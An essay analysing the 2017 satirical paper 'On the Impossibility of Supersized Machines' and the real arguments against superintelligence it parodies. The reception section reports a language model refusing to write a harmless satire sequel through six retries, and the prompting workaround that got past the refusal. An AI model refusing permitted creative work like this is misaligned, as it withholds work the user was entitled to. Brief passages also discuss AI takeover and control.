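# "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines": a parody of arguments against superintelligence

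## The paper, its method and its reception

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) is a satirical paper about artificial intelligence that nine researchers wrote for April Fools' Day. It contains seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human, each copying the form of a familiar argument that no machine can ever be smarter than one. The researchers keep a serious tone throughout and don't name the people whose reasoning they copy, so any pairing of a mock proof with a real argument is a reconstruction.

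Carrick Flynn submitted the paper on 31 March 2017 to arXiv, a public repository where researchers post work without waiting for a journal. The paper is dated 1 April. It is nine pages long and has two joke figures, and arXiv lists it under "Computers and Society" and "Popular Physics". Flynn's co-authors were Ben Garfinkel (the lead author), Miles Brundage, Daniel Filan, Jelena Luketina, Michael Page, Anders Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Max Tegmark. The title page lists no affiliation for three of the nine and gives three others an affiliation with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded.

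A "supersized machine", in the paper's vocabulary, is a machine larger than a human. Cranes and buses qualify, which is the joke. The serious counterpart is superintelligence, which in Bostrom's usage means a system that far outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. (The term has lately picked up a much looser sense. Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as "Superintelligence" is Dumb*, objects to a US executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general.)

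By early 2017 the dispute over superintelligence had spread well beyond philosophy departments. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) listed famous people who thought AI might well drive humans extinct: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Sam Harris, Bill Gates and Tegmark, who had just co-authored the parody. Critics thought the idea of superintelligence was confused, far-fetched, or a distraction from the harm that ordinary software was already doing.

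The seven mock proofs draw on the complexity of the human body, the vagueness of "human-level" largeness, the universality of human largeness, the psychological origins of belief in supersized machines, the combined size of a human and a machine, a "hard problem" of largeness, and quantum mechanics together with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The proof about psychological origins is the easiest to analyze and illustrates the method well.

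### How a parody argument works

A parody argument applies the form of another argument to a different subject and reaches a conclusion that everyone knows is false. If its premises are true, the form must be at fault, because a valid form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, someone might reason that whales are mammals because all whales are animals and some animals are mammals. By the same reasoning, sharks would be mammals, because all sharks are animals too, but sharks are fish. The argument about whales is therefore invalid, even though its conclusion is true.

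Whales are still mammals, though. A parody can take away a reason for believing something. It can't show that the thing is false.

The classic case is about nine centuries old. Anselm of Canterbury defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. He said that even a person who denies God understands this phrase, so God exists at least in that person's understanding. But a thing that exists in reality is greater than the same thing existing only in the understanding. If God existed only in the understanding, one could therefore conceive of something greater than God, which contradicts the definition. So God exists in reality. A Benedictine monk named Gaunilo replied by applying the same steps to a lost island more excellent than all other lands. We understand the description, and an island that exists in reality is more excellent than one that exists only in the mind, so the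 island must exist. Gaunilo did not dispute God's existence, but he thought this proof of it was bad.

Anselm answered that his reasoning worked only for the one thing than which nothing greater can be conceived, and an island is not that thing. Some later defenders added that an island can always gain another palm tree, so "the greatest conceivable island" describes nothing. Whether or not this rescues Anselm, it is the right kind of reply to a parody because it identifies a premise that holds in the original and fails in the copy. Likewise, someone who wants to save one of the serious arguments about intelligence that the paper parodies has to point to a difference between intelligence and size that the argument relies on, not just say that the two are nothing alike.

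Sceptics can also make a more modest reply. Few of them claim to have a strict proof that superintelligence is impossible. They offer considerations that they think make it less likely, and reasoning that fails as proof may still carry some weight as evidence. The parody argues for impossibility in both its title and its abstract, so a sceptic who has only called superintelligence doubtful can fairly complain that it attributes a stronger claim to them than they made.

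Three years after the paper, its lead author, Garfinkel, listed "the obvious impossibility of building machines that are larger than humans" among his research topics in an online question-and-answer thread, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. In the same post he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book very compelling, though he still regarded AI safety as a high-priority field. According to an interview summary the Future of Humanity Institute published that summer, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers that depended on them. These criticisms are consistent with his having led a parody of bad arguments against superintelligence, because refuting arguments on one side does not prove the other side right.

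### The argument from fear

The paper's fourth argument is roughly that supersized machines are impossible because evolution gave humans a fear of large things, and that fear explains why people believe in such machines.

The premise about fear is plausible, and it may even explain why some people worry about large machines, but nothing follows from it about whether large machines exist. Judging a claim by where the belief in it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

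Two critics of AI risk look like possible targets. Pinker, a psychologist known for his work on language and for championing a computational theory of mind, complained in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male" psychology onto the concept of intelligence. His complaint is partly a diagnosis of the people telling the stories, and in that respect it resembles the fourth argument. But he also makes a substantive claim that a system could be clever without wanting to dominate, which one can check without examining anyone's psychology. That claim concerns whether a superintelligence would be dangerous and leaves open whether anyone could build one, so Pinker is a loose fit as the target of a mock proof of impossibility.

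Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, comes closer in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He distinguishes two ways of judging a strange idea, using a story in which people in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. Taking the inside view means engaging with their case on its merits, and after an hour one might be completely convinced. Taking the outside view means ignoring the content of their case and concluding from the robes, the remote compound and the speaking in unison that this is a cult.

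Cegłowski then takes the outside view of people who worry about superintelligence. He calls the belief a religion for atheists, who imagine building a God instead of believing in one at the outset. In his account, the imagined AI is omnipotent and omniscient, and either benevolent or the Devil. The believers feel urgency and need money. He adds that the idea makes people grandiose, and that some in Silicon Valley have begun to act like the scheming machines they fear.

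Cegłowski also spends half the talk on inside-view objections, such as the difficulty of defining "general intelligence" and the lack of any obvious part of a trained network that could be tweaked repeatedly to make it smarter. He grants that there is no reason in principle to think human intelligence is near the natural limit. He uses the outside view only to argue that something about the culture around AI risk "should make us hesitate to take it seriously". He never argues from psychology to impossibility, as the paper's fourth argument does, so if he was the target, the parody is of a cruder argument than his.

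Probability theory helps show how much hesitation is warranted. Let H be a claim and B the fact that many clever people believe it. B is evidence for H only if they would have been less likely to believe H had it been false. If an instinct or a hunger for religion would have produced the belief either way, then P(B given H) equals P(B given not-H). By Bayes' theorem, P(H given B) then equals P(H), so their belief is no evidence for or against the claim.

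As an invented example, if a claim starts at 10% and its believers are three times as likely to hold their opinion if it is true as if it is false, their opinion moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%. If we then learn that they would have believed the claim whether or not it was true, we should return to 10%, not drop to zero. Explaining where a belief came from can cancel the support that the believers' confidence seemed to give, which matters because most people who hold a view on superintelligence are relying on somebody else's confidence. But the explanation isn't evidence against the claim, and it doesn't affect any separate arguments the believers have offered, which have to be assessed on their own.

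The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made more or less that complaint when it answered the talk in January 2017. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* points out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that history would have lost their money. To win the bet, you had to look at the physics and engineering. Similarly, religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and you have to examine the arguments and results to tell them apart.

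MIRI's most useful contribution is a general test for arguments. A good argument should be more persuasive when its conclusion is true than when it is false. If one clown says that 2+2=4 and another says that 2+2=5, the reply "You're a clown" works equally well against both, while "What you said implies that 0=1" works only against the second. The argument from fear fails this test, because one could make it equally well in a world full of cranes and in a world where nothing bigger than a human could ever be built.

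Two parts of Cegłowski's case survive the test better than the parody's version does. One is the argument from track records. In summarising him, MIRI accepts that people who expected the world to transform radically and soon have mostly been wrong. If such beliefs usually turn out false, whatever their causes, that is a good reason to start with a low probability. MIRI replies that the same reasoning would have dismissed the agronomist Norman Borlaug, had he predicted that he would save a billion lives. It would have, but a rule that rejects a great many false predictions and one true one has a decent record. MIRI's better point is that missing every "first" is tolerable when an easy experiment can settle the question, but much less so when the first case might be a catastrophe.

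The other part concerns people who can't judge the arguments at all. MIRI agrees that an idea's crankish appearance is some evidence against it, but holds that the appearance shouldn't matter much once you have heard the actual reasons. This works for listeners who can tell good reasons from bad, but Cegłowski is worried about those who can't. He borrows the idea of epistemic learned helplessness from the blogger Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander noticed that crackpot histories convinced him and that the rebuttals then convinced him too, and he concluded that he would do better to stop trusting his own sense of being convinced. If very clever people can argue you into anything, the fact that they have convinced you is little evidence that they are right. That seems to me to describe many readers' position, and it justifies suspending judgement but not concluding that the clever people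 are wrong.

### Reception

The parody has drawn few recorded responses, and most are friendly. They are largely blog and forum posts by people who already took the risks of AI seriously. None of those described here is a scholarly reply or a sustained attack on the joke.

Alexander was among the first to share the paper. His monthly round-up on Slate Star Codex, *Links 5/17* (2017), introduced it as the Future of Humanity Institute's April Fools' joke and summarized its argument as being that size isn't a well-defined natural concept, so machines could hardly become "larger" than humans. The next item was Kelly's essay, which Alexander said in some cases used exactly the arguments being parodied. Kelly published the essay on 25 April 2017, more than three weeks after the joke appeared, so it can't have been one of the paper's targets, but it is modest evidence that the paper parodies arguments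 people really make.

Three years later, Gertler (2020) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post with the same title. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Gertler called the paper "the best April Fool's Day joke in the history of effective altruism" and reproduced its abstract with a few excerpts. A copy of the post shows a modest score of 24.

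The most elaborate response is a sequel, *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers* (2024). The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had enjoyed the original in 2017 and wanted an AI to write a follow-up. In 2023 he recalled that nobody had yet produced a sequel, and in June 2024 he generated one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. It argues satirically, in some 23,000 words, that machines will never solve a Rubik's Cube faster than a human, although they had been doing so for years. The arguments fall into 16 categories, from philosophy of mind to environmentalism.

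Gwern had the model plan before it wrote, starting with a list of fallacies, then a title, an abstract and a table of contents. It then wrote one section at a time. The model refused at first, on the grounds that satire might mislead people about a serious topic, and six retries didn't help. It complied once Gwern pasted in an opening list of fallacies that another model, ChatGPT-4o, had generated. Unlike the 2017 paper, that list attributes the fallacies to named people, and not all the attributions fit. It correctly links John Searle to his Chinese Room argument, but it also attributes to Milton Friedman the view that superhuman cube-solving would cost more than it is worth.

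In a prompt meant to get a model to write a sequel, Gwern describes the 2017 paper as "highly effective" in advancing the discussion of AI ethics and safety. He offers no support for this claim, so it isn't evidence of the paper's influence. His working notes report that the language models he tried had poor recall of the original and that he had to upload a copy. Because models are trained on enormous quantities of public text, this is weak evidence that few people had written about the paper.

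The parody appeared more recently in *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. Its author thinks the usual arguments on both sides are bad, but that advanced AI would almost certainly strip humans of control. The essay simply refers readers to the parody as a representative sample of the author's opinion of the arguments against AI risk. One reader was confused to be sent to an April Fools' prank. The author agreed that it was a prank, but said it was still a pretty accurate picture of the arguments they had seen "as to why AI can't exist or wouldn't be dangerous if it did". They suggested Cegłowski's talk for something more serious.

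This expects too much of the parody. All seven mock proofs are meant to show that supersized machines are impossible, and none that they would be harmless. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible but not especially dangerous, as Pinker's remark about intelligence and dominance would allow, could enjoy the whole paper without having to change their view.

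## Three arguments about what "larger than a human" means

### Too many ways to measure

The second argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* is that people who predict a machine larger than a human have never said what they mean by "larger". Such a machine might have to match the average human's height, volume or weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Because there are infinitely many such measures and nobody has picked one, the researchers conclude that the predictions are "not even wrong". They add that any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, as machines are today.

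The likely target is the argument that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities and nobody has a correct way to combine them into a single score.

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine said almost exactly this about intelligence. He wrote that it is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". His essay, which also appears on his site The Technium as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, came out a few weeks after the parody, but he had stated the main premise two years earlier. *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015) described human intelligence as "a society of intelligences" that fills a small corner of the space of possible minds, and said that human thinking "is not general at all". Kelly didn't yet say that comparing minds was meaningless, so if the researchers had him in mind, they added that step themselves.

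The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly soon after the 2017 essay, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He left open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but objected to Kelly's inference from its having many. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, but every major-league center fielder is far better at it than Felten because they all beat him at every one of these skills.

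A dominates B when A exceeds B on every relevant measure. People who disagree about how to weight the measures will still agree that A ranks higher. To see why, suppose you combine the measures into a score S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ, where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Every difference mᵢ(A) − mᵢ(B) is positive, so their weighted sum is positive too, and A has the higher score.

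Size works the same way. Here are some invented but realistic figures:

| | Length | Mass | Length relative to the person | Mass relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.7 m | 70 kg | 1 | 1 |
| Fishing rod | 3.4 m | 0.35 kg | 2 | 0.005 |
| Empty cargo ship | 170 m | 7,000,000 kg | 100 | 100,000 |

Let length have weight w and mass have weight 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0 to 1. The person always scores 1. The rod scores 2w + 0.005(1 − w), which is more than 1 only when w is above roughly 0.499, so whether a fishing rod is larger than a person depends on how much you care about length. The ship scores at least 100 for every w. Both comparisons involve many measures of size with no correct weighting, but only the comparison with the rod is indeterminate. The mistake is to assume that when two things can be measured in many ways, each must be larger on some of the measures.

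Dominance requires an agreed list of measures. If the list included "fits through a doorway", the ship would no longer beat a human on every measure. We can reject that measure because it obviously doesn't measure largeness, but it is less obvious which measures to reject for intelligence. A reader made this point in a comment on Felten's post, saying that we pretty much know the component skills of center fielding, but it isn't clear that we understand the components of intelligence as well.

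This is a fair worry, but I doubt it is enough to support the claim of meaninglessness, because ordinary comparisons allow a few exceptions. Kelly notes that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, yet few people conclude that humans are in no sense smarter than squirrels. The words "virtually all" and "of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise mean that a system could lose to us at a handful of things and still qualify.

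Kelly's better argument in the same essay is that minds face trade-offs. An engineer can't optimize every dimension of a design at once, and a "do everything" mind will do each thing less well than a specialist. He therefore expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any single machine to do everything better than we do. This is a claim about what is likely, and it makes sense only if "better than humans at everything" means something. He also concedes at the end that he could be wrong and that the probability of a superhuman AI is greater than zero, which again assumes that the concept has a meaning.

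The trade-off argument has some force as a prediction, but it compares a general machine with the best specialized machines when it should compare it with humans. A center fielder is slower than an Olympic sprinter but still much faster than most people. Trade-offs would leave a general machine worse than us at something only if they pushed its performance below the human level. Whether they do depends on how much computing power, data and engineering the machine has to divide among its abilities. Felten expected a long period in which machines would be better at some things and people at others, with machines gradually overtaking people at more of them.

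### Are humans general?

Kelly's other premise, that human minds are not general-purpose, caused a public quarrel in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess. He said humans are terrible at it because we lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves, and that we seem general to ourselves only because the problems we can think of are the ones we can grasp. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him more fully, including his remark that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

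Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that a brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that creatures who evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, let alone 747s.

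LeCun and three colleagues answered at greater length the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that humans are general in either of Hassabis's senses. Real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is any good at chess. He is by human standards, but an ordinary computer can now run a program that plays far better, and writing one isn't particularly hard.

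Much of this disagreement is about the word "general." Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what brains manage with the resources they have, so both could be right. Neither view implies that machines can't surpass us. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace the goal of "artificial general intelligence" with AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do, and that can also handle tasks we can't do. They expect specialized systems to do better than general ones, so they may be picturing many systems where Bostrom pictures one. Their target is still ambitious, even though they think general intelligence is a myth, and if human abilities are narrow, they are easier for a machine to surpass.

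### Standing on a chair

Hassabis's phrase "given enough time and memory" is close to the idea behind the third mock proof, in which the researchers say that humans already possess "universal largeness". A person can become taller by standing on a chair or climbing onto someone's shoulders, and wider by eating more or putting on a thick sweater. People have joined their bodies together to reach heights of up to 12 metres. The researchers say that no physical law limits this, and conclude that humans can be any size, so no machine could ever really be larger than a human.

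The most plausible target is David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued for what I'll call universality, the claim that humans, given time and tools, can understand anything that can be understood. He expressed similar ideas shortly before the parody, telling Harris (2016) in the interview *Surviving the Cosmos* that there was no limit to what people could learn or to how far they could change the physical world.

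Deutsch starts from the premises that a brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that we can extend its speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He also argues that we can explain whatever is explicable. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post that reproduces the relevant passages of the book, includes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no amount of automation could help, then Rees is in effect claiming that the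 world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers equivalent to appealing to the supernatural.

The mock proof turns this into a claim about who is larger, and it does so by changing the order of two quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). What the chairs and sweaters support, if we're generous about the engineering, is this:

*For every machine, there is some size humans could reach that is larger.*

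What the conclusion needs is this:

*There is some size humans have that no machine exceeds.*

These are different claims. For every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Similarly, people could form a 12-metre tower to exceed a 10-metre crane, and someone could then build a 50-metre crane. "For any human tower, engineers could build a taller machine" is at least as true as the sentence about humans, and the two are compatible. Together they imply that each side could always overtake the other, but not which is taller today. The mock proof also confuses how large humans could be with how large they are, since being able to stand on a chair doesn't make a seated person taller.

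Deutsch doesn't make this mistake, because his claim is about which *kinds* of thing a mind can understand, not how much it can do. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he takes "fundamentally intelligent" to mean capable of all the same types of cognition, and he says we couldn't solve some versions of the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) in the age of the universe. Similarly, a cheap laptop can run the same programs as a supercomputer if it has enough memory and time, and the supercomputer's greater speed doesn't refute this. Nor does he put humans above machines. He guesses in the book that every true AI would be a person, with the same range as us. Size has no obvious counterpart to this range, so the parody misses the careful version of his view.

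But the careful version doesn't rule out superintelligence either, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. A system with exactly our range of understanding that thought a million times faster could far outperform us in nearly every domain. Deutsch would say that we could then speed ourselves up to match. Perhaps we could, though Patel was unconvinced that human memory and speed are so easy to expand, and the machine might be faster than us for some time before we caught up.

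It is also unclear whether universality is true. Some readers of the forum post thought Deutsch had assumed too quickly that running a computation means understanding it. One wrote that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably work out an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still not understand the result. Another thought that if you write everything down, the understanding may belong to the combined system of human and pencil rather than to the human. A further objection is that our failure to find an idea no human could think of is poor evidence that there are none, since we couldn't find one even if it existed. For the same reason, LeCun can't give an example to support his remark about unimaginable problems.

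### A human plus a machine

Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying "My pencil and I are more clever than I". The fifth mock proof applies the same thought to machines of any size. No machine could be larger than that machine and a human together, so the researchers conclude that machines can only supplement human largeness and that it is senseless to imagine one larger than a human. A footnote recommends research on human–machine interfaces and mentions promising work on stilts.

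The probable target is the claim that teams of humans and AI will always beat AI alone. The reasoning is that a person with an AI can do whatever the AI can do, if only by accepting its answer every time, and can sometimes add something. The team is therefore never worse than the AI and is sometimes better. The conclusion drawn is that AI will never surpass us.

The last step compares the machine with the human plus the machine, when the question is whether the machine is larger than the human alone. The same reasoning would prove that no elephant is larger than an ant. A 70 kg person and a 7,000,000 kg ship together weigh 7,000,070 kg, which is more than the ship alone, but the ship is still 100,000 times heavier than the person.

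The most careful argument of this kind appeared eight years after the parody, so it can't be one of the parody's targets. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, on any useful definition of intelligence, AI does not surpass "people acting with the help of AI". They choose this comparison because they think that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters, and that humans have always gained it by using tools. On this view, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors, though their biology has barely changed.

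Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a team of human and machine doesn't always beat the machine alone, since in chess the human can hardly do better than defer to it. But they claim that relatively few real-world cognitive tasks are like chess. In many others, they think, trained humans are already close to the best achievable performance, because the remaining error comes from randomness in the world. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Unlike the parody's version with stilts, these predictions can be refuted by evidence.

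If you want to know what people can accomplish with AI, you should look at people and AI together. I'm less sure that this is the right comparison for the question of control, because it assumes that the machine is working for the human. If a system were acting against its operators, they would have only their own abilities and those of whatever other systems they could rely on, and whether that was enough would depend on how good those other systems were. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss ways to keep AI under control, such as auditing and monitoring, and their optimism depends both on these methods working and on what a cooperative team can do.

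The premise that the team is never worse than the AI is also questionable, because performance, unlike mass, doesn't necessarily add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well humans and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The paper expressed each effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

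On average, the human-AI teams did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The teams beat both by 0.46 when the humans working alone were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse by 0.54.

In one set of experiments they describe, the AI alone was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. The people reading hotel reviews could have matched the AI's 73% by always agreeing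 with it, so the premise is true of what a team could do, but these teams did worse than that.

The figure of −0.23 is not a reliable estimate for teams working today. The experiments are more than three years old, their results varied enormously, and about 85% of the effects came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, teams gained 0.19, but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a human nor an AI could do alone, where a team might be most valuable. The difference between tasks where the human was stronger and tasks where the AI was stronger seems more likely to hold today than the average does. If it holds, better AI would push more tasks into the group where a human with the final say makes the results worse. Better-designed teams might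 avoid this by giving each partner only the parts it does best. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division of labour in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

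## Three arguments from what science has not explained

The other three mock proofs in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* start from things that scientists can't yet explain. The paper's opening argument is that we don't fully understand human growth. Developmental biologists can explain only roughly how a fertilized egg becomes an adult several orders of magnitude larger. They know of genetic markers that correlate with largeness, but they have no complete theory of its causes, and the paper predicts that they never will because the body has tens of thousands of proteins. It concludes that since we can't understand what makes humans large, we will never build a machine that is larger.

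"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" blames the body's "irreducible complexity", a phrase from the intelligent design movement. The biochemist Michael Behe popularized it in the 1990s to describe biological systems that stop working if any one part is removed. He claimed that such systems couldn't have evolved in small steps, so somebody must have designed them. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this. The phrase is probably a dig, since Behe also concluded that something couldn't happen because he couldn't see how it could.

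### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a serious argument of this kind about the brain. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

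AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out Allen and Greaves's reasoning premise by premise. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, we must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought all of these unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves supposed that superhuman machines might arrive one day. In a footnote, the parody explains why it argues that supersized machines are impossible, and not merely unlikely to arrive soon. Many academics who worry about such machines already accept the weaker claim, and think it worth preparing for distant or improbable events, as people do when they put on a seatbelt. So even if Allen and Greaves were right about 2045, that wouldn't be a reason to ignore the subject.

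The mock proof assumes, without saying so, that people must understand how nature produces a capacity before they can build something that has it. Allen and Greaves state their version of this premise openly: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". But people built the first cranes without knowing anything about growth hormone. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin made the same point about flight: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly" (quoted in Rapaport 2024, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*).

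Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand. This was not a strong reply, because Allen and Greaves had already argued that a scan is of little use unless you know how the scanned parts behave. Neural networks are a much better counterexample. Engineers choose a network's layout, a supply of examples and a measure of error. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the error, and nobody has to know what the numbers end up doing.

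Researchers have tried hard to find out. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand its models' mechanisms, but has moved over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar retreat from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and models kept getting more capable in the meantime.

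Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and thinks researchers can now understand most of the neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, the understanding came after the models, and Allen and Greaves required it to come first. Trained networks therefore refute that requirement as a general rule, though this doesn't establish that training can produce every human ability.

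### A claim of mathematical impossibility

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith do argue that mathematics rules out any AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. The book first came out five years after the parody, so it can't have been a target.

Rapaport reconstructs the argument from the first edition as follows. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. But the brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems well enough to make such predictions. The first premise is close to the mock proof's, and Rapaport rejects it because AI aims to get similar results by whatever method.

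He also finds that the argument uses "cannot" in two senses. Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. That proof covers all possible methods, but their own evidence mostly concerns existing ones. When they consider whether new mathematics might help, they cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

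The best defence is a more recent one, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026), which rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, when following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow the example of a gamble that isn't ergodic. Each round multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so your expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply your wealth by 0.9, or about 0.949 a round. If you start with $100 and win 50 of 100 rounds, you end with 52 cents. Your expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, because a few very lucky players pull up the average.

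Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning fails for a related reason. A low error rate on past data guarantees good performance only if future cases come from the same distribution. Human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that past data don't capture, so no training sample is adequate. This is a much better argument than the mock proof, because it applies to a trained network whether or not anyone understands the brain.

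Still, a system could succeed without a guarantee that it will. People also learn from a limited past and then meet new situations, and Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can respond to these adequately without preparation. As strict materialists, they must think it does this by physical means. They would need to show that no artefact could do the same, but their argument shows at most that nobody can write down the brain's equations and measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles.

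Landgrebe and Smith describe an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They grant that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis, but they predict that well-designed tests will show machines failing on sequences of text absent from their training material. That prediction now looks poor. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This problem about the difficulty of algebraic calculations had been open since the late 1970s, so no training set contained a proof. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has strict rules and that they mainly meant open-ended environments, but this would narrow their prediction considerably.

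### Living large

In its sixth mock proof, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" grants that a machine might match a human in physical extension. But it says "large" also has a second and "more meaningful" sense, the one we use when we call someone "larger than life". It claims that this largeness is a non-physical property. To build a truly large machine, we would have to solve the "hard problem" of what the property is and how it arises, and science may be unable to do so because it deals only with the physical world. The paper concludes that machines will never *truly* be large.

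The philosopher David Chalmers introduced the phrase "hard problem" in the 1990s. In his terms, the "easy" problems are to explain how a brain discriminates, remembers and reports, and the hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. The parody is probably not aimed at Chalmers himself, because he has argued that a machine with the right organization would be conscious.

John Searle fits better. In 1980 he attacked what he called strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", as *Integral Biomathics* quotes him. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer also only follows rules, so Searle concluded that running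 a program can't be enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and would still not understand Chinese.

Whoever is right about that, the room's answers are excellent. Searle stipulated this, so his argument gives no reason to expect machines to perform worse than people. It becomes an argument against superintelligence only if "understand" is used in two senses. "Machines can't understand" is about an inner state, while "a superintelligence would understand more than we do" is about what a system can accomplish. Bostrom's definition requires only the accomplishments, so a machine could meet it and be dangerous without the inner state, just as a crane can be dangerous without ever having "lived large".

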